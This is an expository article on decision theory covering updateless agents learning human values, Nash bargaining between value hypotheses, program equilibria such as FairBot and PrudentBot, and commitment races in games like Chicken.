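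There are two versions of the problem. In the first, each hypothesis about human values cares only about the world in which it is true. In the second, each cares equally about both worlds, so if people value puppies, they also want the AI to have made puppies in the world where people value rainbows. The AI's four policies have these expected utilities:

| Policy | Each hypothesis cares about its own world | Each hypothesis cares about both worlds |
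|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people do not value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, UDT recommends finding out what people value and making it. In the second, the AI always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies. This policy scores 100 against 95 only because rainbows are easier to make.

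Appel, who discovered the problem, calls hypotheses "nosy neighbors" if utility under them depends on what happens in other worlds. Demski thinks such preferences are hard to rule out, though they may seem bizarre. For example, somebody might value certain patterns wherever they occur in mathematics. Mathematics contains a description of each possible world, or at least a good approximation, so that person's utility depends on what happens in worlds that are not real. The effect can also arise indirectly, such as when a powerful being in the puppy world simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what the AI does there.

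The designers could give such hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski objects that human values may be like this. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* suggested making the AI want its actions to match the values it observes, instead of wanting those values satisfied everywhere. That would let the AI learn, but it would overrule people whose values extend to other worlds.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

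Demski's solution is to have the hypotheses bargain, an idea that Garrabrant and Appel had suggested to him. His 2024 essay illustrates it with a short version of the repeated mugging. The agent has $500, and Omega will make its offer five times on the same toss. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails:

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
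|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

Average wealth is highest with five payments, so an ordinary UDT agent would give Omega everything. The bargaining agent pays twice and then stops.

*Geometric UDT* turns this into a general procedure:

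1. Split the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Work out π_b, the policy that an updateful agent would follow. This is the fallback if the hypotheses cannot agree on anything better.
3. For each policy π, calculate how much each hypothesis expects to gain over the fallback.
4. Choose the policy that makes the product of these gains largest:

argmax_π Πᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)].

Economists call this rule the Nash bargaining solution. It favours balanced gains, since gains of 5 and 5 have a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 1 have a product of 9.

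An agent using the formula should consider only policies that do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis. This condition is needed because, as a commenter pointed out, two losses multiply to give a positive number. In the first version of the puppies problem, the fallback is to make what people value. Making what they do not value loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other, for a product of 9,000. The other three policies have a product of zero, so without the condition the agent would choose the worst policy. With it, the agent makes what people value.

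In the second version, let s be the share of the rainbow world that the AI fills with rainbows plus the share of the puppy world that it fills with them, so s runs from 0 to 2. The rainbow hypothesis gets 100s and the puppy hypothesis gets 90(2 − s). Under the fallback, s is 1 and they get 100 and 90. Their gains over the fallback are 100(s − 1) and 90(1 − s), so one gains only if the other loses. The AI therefore has to keep s at 1, which gives each hypothesis exactly what it got under the fallback. Making what people do not value in each world also keeps s at 1, so the AI needs a further rule to stay with the fallback when nothing improves on it.

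The hypotheses can gain from trade if variety is valuable under each. Suppose a world's value under the puppy hypothesis is proportional to the square root of the share filled with puppies, and likewise for rainbows. Bargaining then leads the AI to fill half of each world with puppies and half with rainbows. The rainbow hypothesis gets about 141 instead of 100, and the puppy hypothesis about 127 instead of 90.

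Demski notes that there is always some prior under which UDT could recommend the chosen policy. He calls this the "fair" prior and contrasts it with the "honest" prior, which expresses what the agent believes. In the second version, without the taste for variety, the fair prior gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, which makes every value of s equally good.

### Hypotheses with a veto

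The agent rules out any departure from the fallback that leaves a hypothesis worse off, so two hypotheses with exactly opposite utilities block every gain. Any change that affects them harms one of them and is ruled out. A change that does not affect them gives them gains of zero, which makes the whole product zero however much the other hypotheses gain. A commenter asked whether a single opposed pair therefore spoils the whole scheme, and Demski agreed that it does, unless he had made a mistake.

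Demski expects such pairs to be common, with machine learning producing sets of hypotheses so broad that every utility function has an exact opposite. No policy can then improve on the fallback for all of them. He suggests requiring agreement only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that is very likely to include the true human values. In the second version of his example, puppies and rainbows are an opposed pair, apart from the difference in scale. Bargaining protects learning in that version only by returning the AI to the updateful policy.

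The lizards also have a veto, and they would use it to block the payment to Omega, however improbable Lizard World was, unless the agent could offer them something else. Paying is worth $4,950 if the agent is on Earth, but the fallback is to act updatefully, which the lizards reward.

The result also depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. In a single counterfactual mugging, if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the heads hypothesis, so the agent refuses. If one hypothesis covers both outcomes of the fair coin, paying has an expected gain of $4,950, so the agent pays. The agent in the five-round example paid twice only because Demski set the fallback at $0. With refusal as the fallback and separate hypotheses for heads and tails, it would never pay.

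Demski acknowledged in 2024 that the branch that pays has no reason to agree, but thought it might as part of a larger bargain. For example, Omega might also offer the reverse game on the same toss, asking for $100 on tails and, on heads, rewarding an agent that would have paid on tails. An agent that agrees to both games gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so each hypothesis would accept the pair on its own.

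A second formula raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability before multiplying, so the result depends less on how the agent splits its prior into hypotheses. Suppose the agent divides a prize between two equally likely hypotheses. Maximizing the plain product gives each of them half. If the agent lists the second hypothesis as two identical hypotheses, each half as likely, the plain product becomes x(1 − x)², where x is the first hypothesis's share, and it is largest when x is one third. The weighted product is still largest at one half. Weighting does not help with the coin, because different policies are better under heads and under tails, and a hypothesis can block a change however small its probability.

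### Whether always making rainbows was right

One commenter thought UDT gave the correct answer in the second version. They argued that if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, the AI has no reason to find out and should make rainbows because they are easier to make. Another thought the opposite intuition arises because the example leaves out that people want an AI to follow a good process for working out their values, which is different from maximising an average over guesses.

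Demski replied that it depends on what the even odds mean. If people really care half about puppies and half about rainbows, he agrees that the AI should make rainbows. But if they have definite values and do not yet know them, filling the universe with rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who turn out to value puppies. He argued that Geometric UDT is better according to people's true values, whatever they are.

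That last claim does not follow from the figures. If people value rainbows in both worlds, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them and bargaining is worth 100. If they value puppies in both worlds, always making rainbows is worth nothing and bargaining is worth 90. Neither policy is better in both cases. Bargaining does guarantee that people will do at least as well, by their true values, as they would have done with an updateful AI. In an earlier draft of his reply, Demski conceded that the benefit of having an AI learn our values depends on those values not extending equally to other worlds.

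He also mentioned treating uncertainty about values as Knightian, as infra-Bayesian agents do. Planning for the worst case in this example means choosing s so that 100s = 90(2 − s), which gives each hypothesis about 94.7. That is close to the bargaining result but, unlike bargaining, it relies on comparing the two utility scales. If puppies were worth 110 instead of 90, UDT would switch to always making puppies, while the bargaining agent would still make whatever people turned out to value. The commenter's argument that rainbows take fewer resources to make therefore assumes that we can compare how much two rival accounts of our values are worth, and the example stipulates the numbers for that comparison.

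## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

In most of the problems so far, a predictor can examine the agent but not vice versa. If two programs can read each other's code, each can make its action depend on what the other would do. They can then cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma they play only once, even if they are not copies of each other.

### Program games

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this setting its standard form in 2004. Each player in an ordinary game submits a program, which receives the source code of the other programs and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning that no player could gain by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

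In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and a player who submits anything else against a CliqueBot gets at most 1, so both players submitting CliqueBot is a Nash equilibrium.

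Tennenholtz used the same idea to prove a general result known as a folk theorem, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that some choice of strategies yields, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. For example, two programs that recognise each other could each cooperate with probability p, for an average payoff of 1 + p each. This is an equilibrium for every p from 0 to 1.

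CliqueBot is too fragile for practical use. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if one contains an extra comment or is written in a different programming language. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what the opponent does, however its code is written. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

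Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. The first FairBot cooperates if PA proves B, and the second cooperates if PA proves A. PA can establish this from their code, so PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B.
2. Suppose PA proves "A and B". It then proves A and B separately.
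3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
4. PA can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

FairBot cooperates with its own copy, though mutual defection may look equally consistent, because it needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A program that defected only if it found a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperated, would defect against its own copy by the same argument.

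The two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use different axioms. For example, one can search for proofs in PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, while the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. They still cooperate because each can use any proof in PA.

### PrudentBot and the logic of match-ups

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

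Barasz and colleagues use a joke about a cold virus to answer the concern that exploiting CooperateBot is unkind. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital but almost certainly will not. One can therefore describe it as cooperating with you unconditionally, but nobody thinks they should repay it by infecting their friends.

PrudentBot's second search uses stronger axioms than its first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot's search fails requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot's second search therefore uses PA+1, which is PA with that assumption added as an axiom.

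FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of modal agents, programs whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler programs. Provability logic gives a mechanical way to calculate the result of any match between two modal agents without searching for proofs. The calculation finds both programs' actions level by level. At level 0, every claim that something is provable counts as true. At each higher level, "PA proves P" counts as true if P holds at every level below. Each program's action eventually stops changing, and that final action is the one it takes in the match.

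| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
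| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

The calculation also confirms that PrudentBot needs PA+1. With PA in both searches, it would defect against its own copy from level 1 onwards. The second search is necessary too, because Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only how the opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, so the agent has the same information about both opponents.

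No modal agent is best against every opponent. If two of them ever act differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one would expect to meet, but they have no precise way to specify those opponents.

### Searches that stop

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to k symbols. Two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them either guessed that the programs would defect or gave an invalid argument that they would cooperate.

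Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a search limit f(k) that grows fast enough with k, which for a well-designed proof system means faster than the logarithm of k. If the system proves

for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold k̂ such that it also proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

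To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so the theorem's condition holds. The proof fits within the limit because one argument of fixed length covers all values of k. Applying that argument to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, which takes about log k symbols. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided that each program searches longer when its opponent's code is longer.

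Critch sees this as a challenge to CDT, similar to Newcomb's problem. The opponent has already read FairBot's code, so CDT seems to recommend switching to defection at the last moment. But a program that made the switch would have different code, and a FairBot that read it would not cooperate. The person who submits the program has no such conflict with CDT, because their choice of code causally affects what the other program does.

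Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. DUPOC is never exploited, and CUPOD never exploits its opponent. CUPOD's behaviour depends heavily on its proof-length limit. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates with DefectBot because even the obvious proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

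### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC and CUPOD play each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues answered this question for a particular proof system S in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026). They call the programs DupocBot and CupodBot and give both the same limit k.

S consists of PA, a symbol for each of the two actions, and an axiom that the two symbols stand for 0 and 1 in an unspecified order. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Because S is symmetric between the two actions, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. Duclaux and colleagues call this exchange transposition.

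Transposing DupocBot gives CupodBot, and transposing CupodBot gives DupocBot. This settles their match in four steps:

1. Suppose DupocBot takes action a and CupodBot takes action b.
2. Transpose both programs. Each search succeeds or fails as before, so each program now takes the opposite action. CupodBot, which has replaced DupocBot, takes the opposite of a.
3. The transposed match has the same two programs in it, so CupodBot must still take action b. Therefore b is the opposite of a.
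4. One program cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot is never exploited, so it must be the one that defects.

DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0, for every value of k. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof short enough to find. The argument requires a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. If the system represented "cooperate" as 1, swapping the actions in a proof could make it longer.

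Duclaux and colleagues also formalised the theory in the proof-checking language Lean. They designed the definitions and statements, and Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code over about two months. For the bounded version of Löb's theorem, Critch and colleagues had assumed that S can verify a proof using resources proportional to its length. In the formalisation, Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker, polynomial bound and show that it is enough.

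The formal work also exposed an error by Critch and colleagues, who had stated that a certain program cooperates with CooperateBot. The program defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Once its proof-search limit is large enough, it defects against everyone. If the program provably defects, then "if I cooperate, you defect" is also provable, because its first half is provably false, so the program finds that proof and defects. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the program defects. This is the same kind of spurious proof that makes an agent take $5 instead of $10.

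### Proving that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program against itself. The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search fails.

The shortest proof of what a program does can be longer than the program's search limit. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so it defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

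Suppose DupocBot meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. The program's proof search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own length limit, that the search fails. A proof that short would yield a proof in S, about k symbols long, that no proof in S of about that length reaches a contradiction, and nobody knows whether such proofs exist.

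The same question arises for PrudentBot. In the unbounded theory, it can use PA+1 to prove that another program's search fails, but a bounded program can only search longer. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot that uses the limit k for both of its searches. It cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the short proofs exist, and otherwise defects against both. The original result for PrudentBot therefore does not automatically carry over to a program that could run.

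### Knowing only part of the other program

Players often know something about each other without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might face. The distribution depends on the opponent's real program but may not identify it.

Some information about an opponent's program makes no difference to the outcome of a game. Suppose each player could always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibria in which players do not randomise then have the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

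One set of experiments uses eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate the opponent against simple test programs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. With full information, there are equilibria in which the players always cooperate, equilibria in which they always defect, and one in which they both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every equilibrium in which they always cooperate, the players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

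To see which equilibrium a population would reach, they simulated replicator dynamics, under which programs that earn more than average grow as a share of the population. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. The proportion fell to 97.5% when they added two more programs, one of which defects only against DupocBot.

They then blurred the programs' information in two ways. In the behavioural version, a program is more likely to confuse two opponents that act alike. In the syntactic version, it is more likely to confuse two whose code is alike. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. Each program also has a caution level, which is the probability it must give to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate before it does so. The lowest transparency at which full cooperation became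 an equilibrium was:

| Caution level | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency where they cycled without settling.

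The sharp thresholds depend on the unproved assumption that S has no short proofs that a search fails, which affects two of the pairings in this set. If S does have such proofs, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency. The experiments cover only a few hand-picked programs, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

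### Simulation in place of proof

Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice, but running one is easy. A program that simulates its opponent will never finish, though, if the opponent is also simulating it. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a version of FairBot that solves this problem. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one program cooperates without simulating. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that action, so both players cooperate. With ε at 5%, the chain contains 19 simulations on average.

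With the original payoffs, a player's result is 1, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 if the player does. Suppose a program cooperates with this FairBot with probability q. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the program earns

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

on average. If ε is below one half, this is largest at q = 1, so the best reply is always to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that two of these programs form a cooperative equilibrium even if they use different values of ε. The price is a slight vulnerability. With ε at 5%, DefectBot gets 1.1 on average and FairBot gets 0.95.

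The method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this growth but may not provide enough information. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 must help to punish whichever of the other two defected first. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, it cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

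Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and the count determines its round in an imaginary repeated game. It then runs every program on shortened versions of the sequence, which place them in earlier rounds. In the first round a program acts without simulating anyone, so the process always ends. By the last round each program has a full history and can work out from it which players to punish. These programs can achieve any payoffs that are possible with coordinated strategies, provided each player gets strictly more than the level to which the others could hold them. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. They do not know exactly how much it can achieve.

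Some researchers favour simulation because it is easy to implement and works on programs that nobody can interpret. Critch and colleagues argue that proof can be more efficient, since a search that tries the right hypothesis first can avoid a loop that simulation has to run step by step. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach, in which each player's policy is readable code and a language model reads the opponent's code and writes a reply to it. The method solved several simple coordination games and a foraging task on a grid. Unlike a proof, a language model's reading of the code does not guarantee that the opponent will cooperate.

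### Programs described by numbers

Most modern learning systems consist of numerical parameters that training adjusts gradually. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, adapt program games to such systems. In their simplest model, player i chooses a number θᵢ between −B and B, and cooperates with probability

σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number.

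Suppose both players start near zero and adjust their own numbers to increase their own payoffs. With the original payoffs, a small increase in θᵢ makes player i slightly more likely to cooperate, at a cost of 1 per unit of probability. It also makes the other player more likely to cooperate, by γ times as much, and each unit of that is worth 2. The increase therefore pays if γ is above one half. For general payoffs R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone, the threshold is

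γ\* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

provided the denominator is positive.

This determines only the direction in which learning starts. For example, with γ = 0.8 and B = 10, both players begin by moving towards cooperation. But if both reach 10, one of them can raise its payoff from 2 to about 2.64 by switching to −10, where it cooperates with probability 0.12 while the other still cooperates with probability 0.88. Both playing 10 is therefore not an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues give a separate test for equilibria of this kind, which holds one player at the limit and checks the other's payoff across its whole range.

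In another version, the players learned how to respond to each other using a small neural network. Players that started out 1.5 times as sensitive to the other's number as to their own reached high payoffs. Those that started with no sensitivity to either did not reliably learn to cooperate. In the simple model the players cannot choose γ, whereas in a program game anyone can submit a program that ignores the opponent's code, so part of what program equilibrium is meant to explain is built into the model.

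### Proof lengths and the choice of equilibrium

Critch proves that bounded FairBots cooperate above some threshold k̂ but does not calculate it. Duclaux and colleagues likewise establish many outcomes only "for all sufficiently large k". If the threshold were astronomically high, proof-based cooperation would be useless in practice. Levine therefore asks for an explicit threshold in one standard proof system. As a first step, Levine suggests running bounded searches for particular pairs of programs in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

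Even with short proofs, players would have to settle on one of many equilibria. Mutual cooperation is an obvious target in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other games have several good outcomes that favour different players. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn such games into bargaining problems without resolving them. In Slepnev's game, for example, two players who claim shares of $10 could submit programs that enforce an equal split, or programs that give one of them $9 and the other $1. Compatible programs can verify a deal by reading each other's code, but the players have to choose their programs before seeing each other's.

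## Commitment and bargaining between updateless agents

When two players could agree on any of several deals, each would like to fix its own program first and leave the other to adapt. An updateless agent is well placed to do this because it can choose its policy without waiting to see what anyone else does, but it loses this advantage when it meets another updateless agent.

### Committing before thinking

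The game of Chicken shows the difficulty. Suppose the two drivers have these payoffs, with yours first in each pair:

| | Other driver dares | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You dare | −10, −10 | 4, 1 |
| You swerve | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

If you throw your steering wheel out of the window and the other driver sees it, their best reply is to swerve, and you get 4. If they throw theirs out first, you get 1. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this incentive drives agents to commit as early as they can. It concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such agents threaten others whenever they expect the victim to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves.

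Let p be your probability that the other driver is committing to dare at this moment. If you commit too, you get 4 when they are not committing and −10 when they are, for an expected payoff of 4 − 14p. If you wait, you can swerve when you see their commitment. If you both swerve when neither commits, waiting has an expected payoff of 2 − p, so committing is better if p is below 2/13, or about 15%. Two drivers who each put p at 10% expect 2.6 from committing and 1.9 from waiting, so they both commit and crash.

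Each driver might have corrected its guess about the other by thinking longer, but each believed it would lose the race if it stopped to think. Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing bullies. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand, and when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents that act like idiots when they face a committed opponent. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If the other player demands $6 and you think $5 is fair, you should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets less than $5 on average, however early they committed to the demand. The same approach works in Chicken. Suppose you think it is fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves,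 so that each driver expects 2.5. If you dare with probability r against a driver committed to daring, that driver expects 4 − 14r, which is below 2.5 when r is above about 0.107. Daring 11% of the time makes the commitment unprofitable, but it also lowers your own expected payoff from 1 to about −0.2.

This policy also limits the damage when players disagree about fairness. If the other player sincerely believes that $6 is its fair share, the two fail to agree about one time in six, which is much better than a war. But the policy needs a standard of fairness, and Yudkowsky said he had no way to derive the solution from first principles. Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn the example into a general decision theory. Kokotajlo agreed that a rational agent would probably do something like this, but he was less sure that the AI systems people build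 would.

### Moving first in logical time

Forbidding early commitments would not end the race, because the order that matters depends on what each player knows about the other's choice, not on when each player chooses. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that game theorists call two choices simultaneous if neither player knows the other's choice when making its own, even if one player chose an hour earlier.

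Researchers extend this idea to reasoning and call the resulting order logical time. Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the game in her head, loses, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game comes earlier in logical time. Similarly, if an agent predicts another agent's decision and responds to it, the first agent's decision comes later in logical time, even if it acts first. Logical time has no formal definition, and when two agents predict each other, each one's decision may come after the other's.

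In 2009 Dai suggested that if A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A, then B moves first, because B can treat A's choice as a response to its own. The agent with less computing power would therefore win at Chicken, much as the human who wrote 9 did against a UDT agent in Slepnev's game. Moving first is a disadvantage in rock-paper-scissors, where the player who can predict the other wins. Yudkowsky resisted the conclusion about Chicken because he thought extra computing power should never harm a rational agent. He argued that since both players want to move first, neither is likely to succeed.

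Demski describes the problem for UDT in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. A UDT agent has an advantage over updateful agents because they treat its policy as fixed and respond to it. When two UDT agents meet, each tries to work out how the other's policy depends on its own, while also trying to settle its own policy first. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The race leaves each agent less time to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing one action.

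Demski adds that two separate agents, unlike the possible selves of one UDT agent, have no reason to share a prior. People's beliefs tend to agree because they have learned from the same world, and agents that set aside what they have learned lose this source of agreement. He therefore thinks that agents need to learn how others behave, for example from similar games they play or imagine. But repeated play allows many stable patterns, including some that are bad for everyone.

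### Strategic advantage against information

Soto, Demski's collaborator on logical updatelessness, argued in 2024 that these races reflect a trade-off that no decision theory can escape. Letting your action depend on information about others helps you respond well to them, but also lets them influence what you do. A driver who dares only if the other swerves will never crash, but an opponent who knows this will dare, so the driver swerves and gets 1. A driver who always dares gets 4 against an opponent who adapts, but −10 against one who also always dares.

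Soto argues that an agent that learns everything first and then decides which information to use still has to choose between updating and being updateless. If its procedure for deciding depends on the information, other agents can still exploit that dependence; otherwise, the agent is simply being updateless. An agent can be updateless about some facts and not others, but which facts it should choose depends on what it believes about other agents.

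The compromise mentioned earlier, an agent that is updateless about its observations but not its calculations, would have no reason to commit hastily. Soto told a commenter who favoured this compromise that other agents might not follow the same rule. In Chicken, such an agent swerves once it has calculated that its opponent will dare, so an opponent that commits to daring without thinking beats it.

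Yudkowsky objected that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness. He argued that an updateless agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant. The only exception would be if some perverse agent punished it specifically for knowing something, and that agent would lose by doing so.

Soto accepted this account and said that describing agents as "scared" of information was a simplification. The agent may learn anything, but its prior must determine in advance when its actions should depend on what it learns. An agent whose prior makes timid opponents likely will dare whatever it learns, while an agent with a different prior may adapt. Two agents with the first kind of prior will crash, even though each follows the best policy according to its own prior.

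Researchers still disagree about whether highly capable agents would have compatible priors. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness. He distinguished tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, from tasks that become harder as everyone improves, such as beating a copy of yourself. He placed bargaining in the second group, because smarter agents can also find better ways to get a larger share. The comparison with Go is imperfect, since only one player can win, whereas both drivers in a game of Chicken gain by avoiding a crash. Soto allowed that intelligence might help agents coordinate more than it helps them cheat, but he saw this as an extra assumption that needs an argument.

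### A minority of CDT agents

Dai found a different problem, which requires no threats. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* describes a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents that nobody can identify. The agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before.

Let q be the share of UDT agents. Their decisions go together, so each compares a world in which they all cooperate with one in which they all defect. The CDT agents defect in both. If the UDT agents cooperate, each earns 2 when it meets another UDT agent and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2q. If they defect, each earns 1. They should therefore cooperate if q is above one half. A CDT agent then earns 3 from each UDT agent it meets and 1 from each CDT agent, for an average of

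3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1.

With q at 0.9, UDT agents earn 1.8 and CDT agents earn 2.8, so a CDT agent here has good reason not to switch to UDT. This conflicts with the claim, often made by supporters of UDT, that an agent following another theory would choose to switch to UDT if it could.

In a 2009 exchange with Dai, Yudkowsky suggested that the UDT agents could defect to discourage anyone from creating CDT agents. This works only if the creator responds to incentives. If a CDT agent arises from a random mutation, defecting cannot deter it, and the UDT agents still do better by cooperating with one another.

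Another reply is that the CDT agents gain from being in a small group, not from their decision theory. In a model with two groups of agents, each group makes one joint decision and cares only about its own members. If a group with share s of the population switches from defecting to cooperating, each member gains 1 in meetings within the group and loses 1 in meetings with outsiders. The average change is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, whatever the other group does. This is positive only if s is more than one half, so the larger group cooperates and the smaller one defects, even if both reason in the same sophisticated way.

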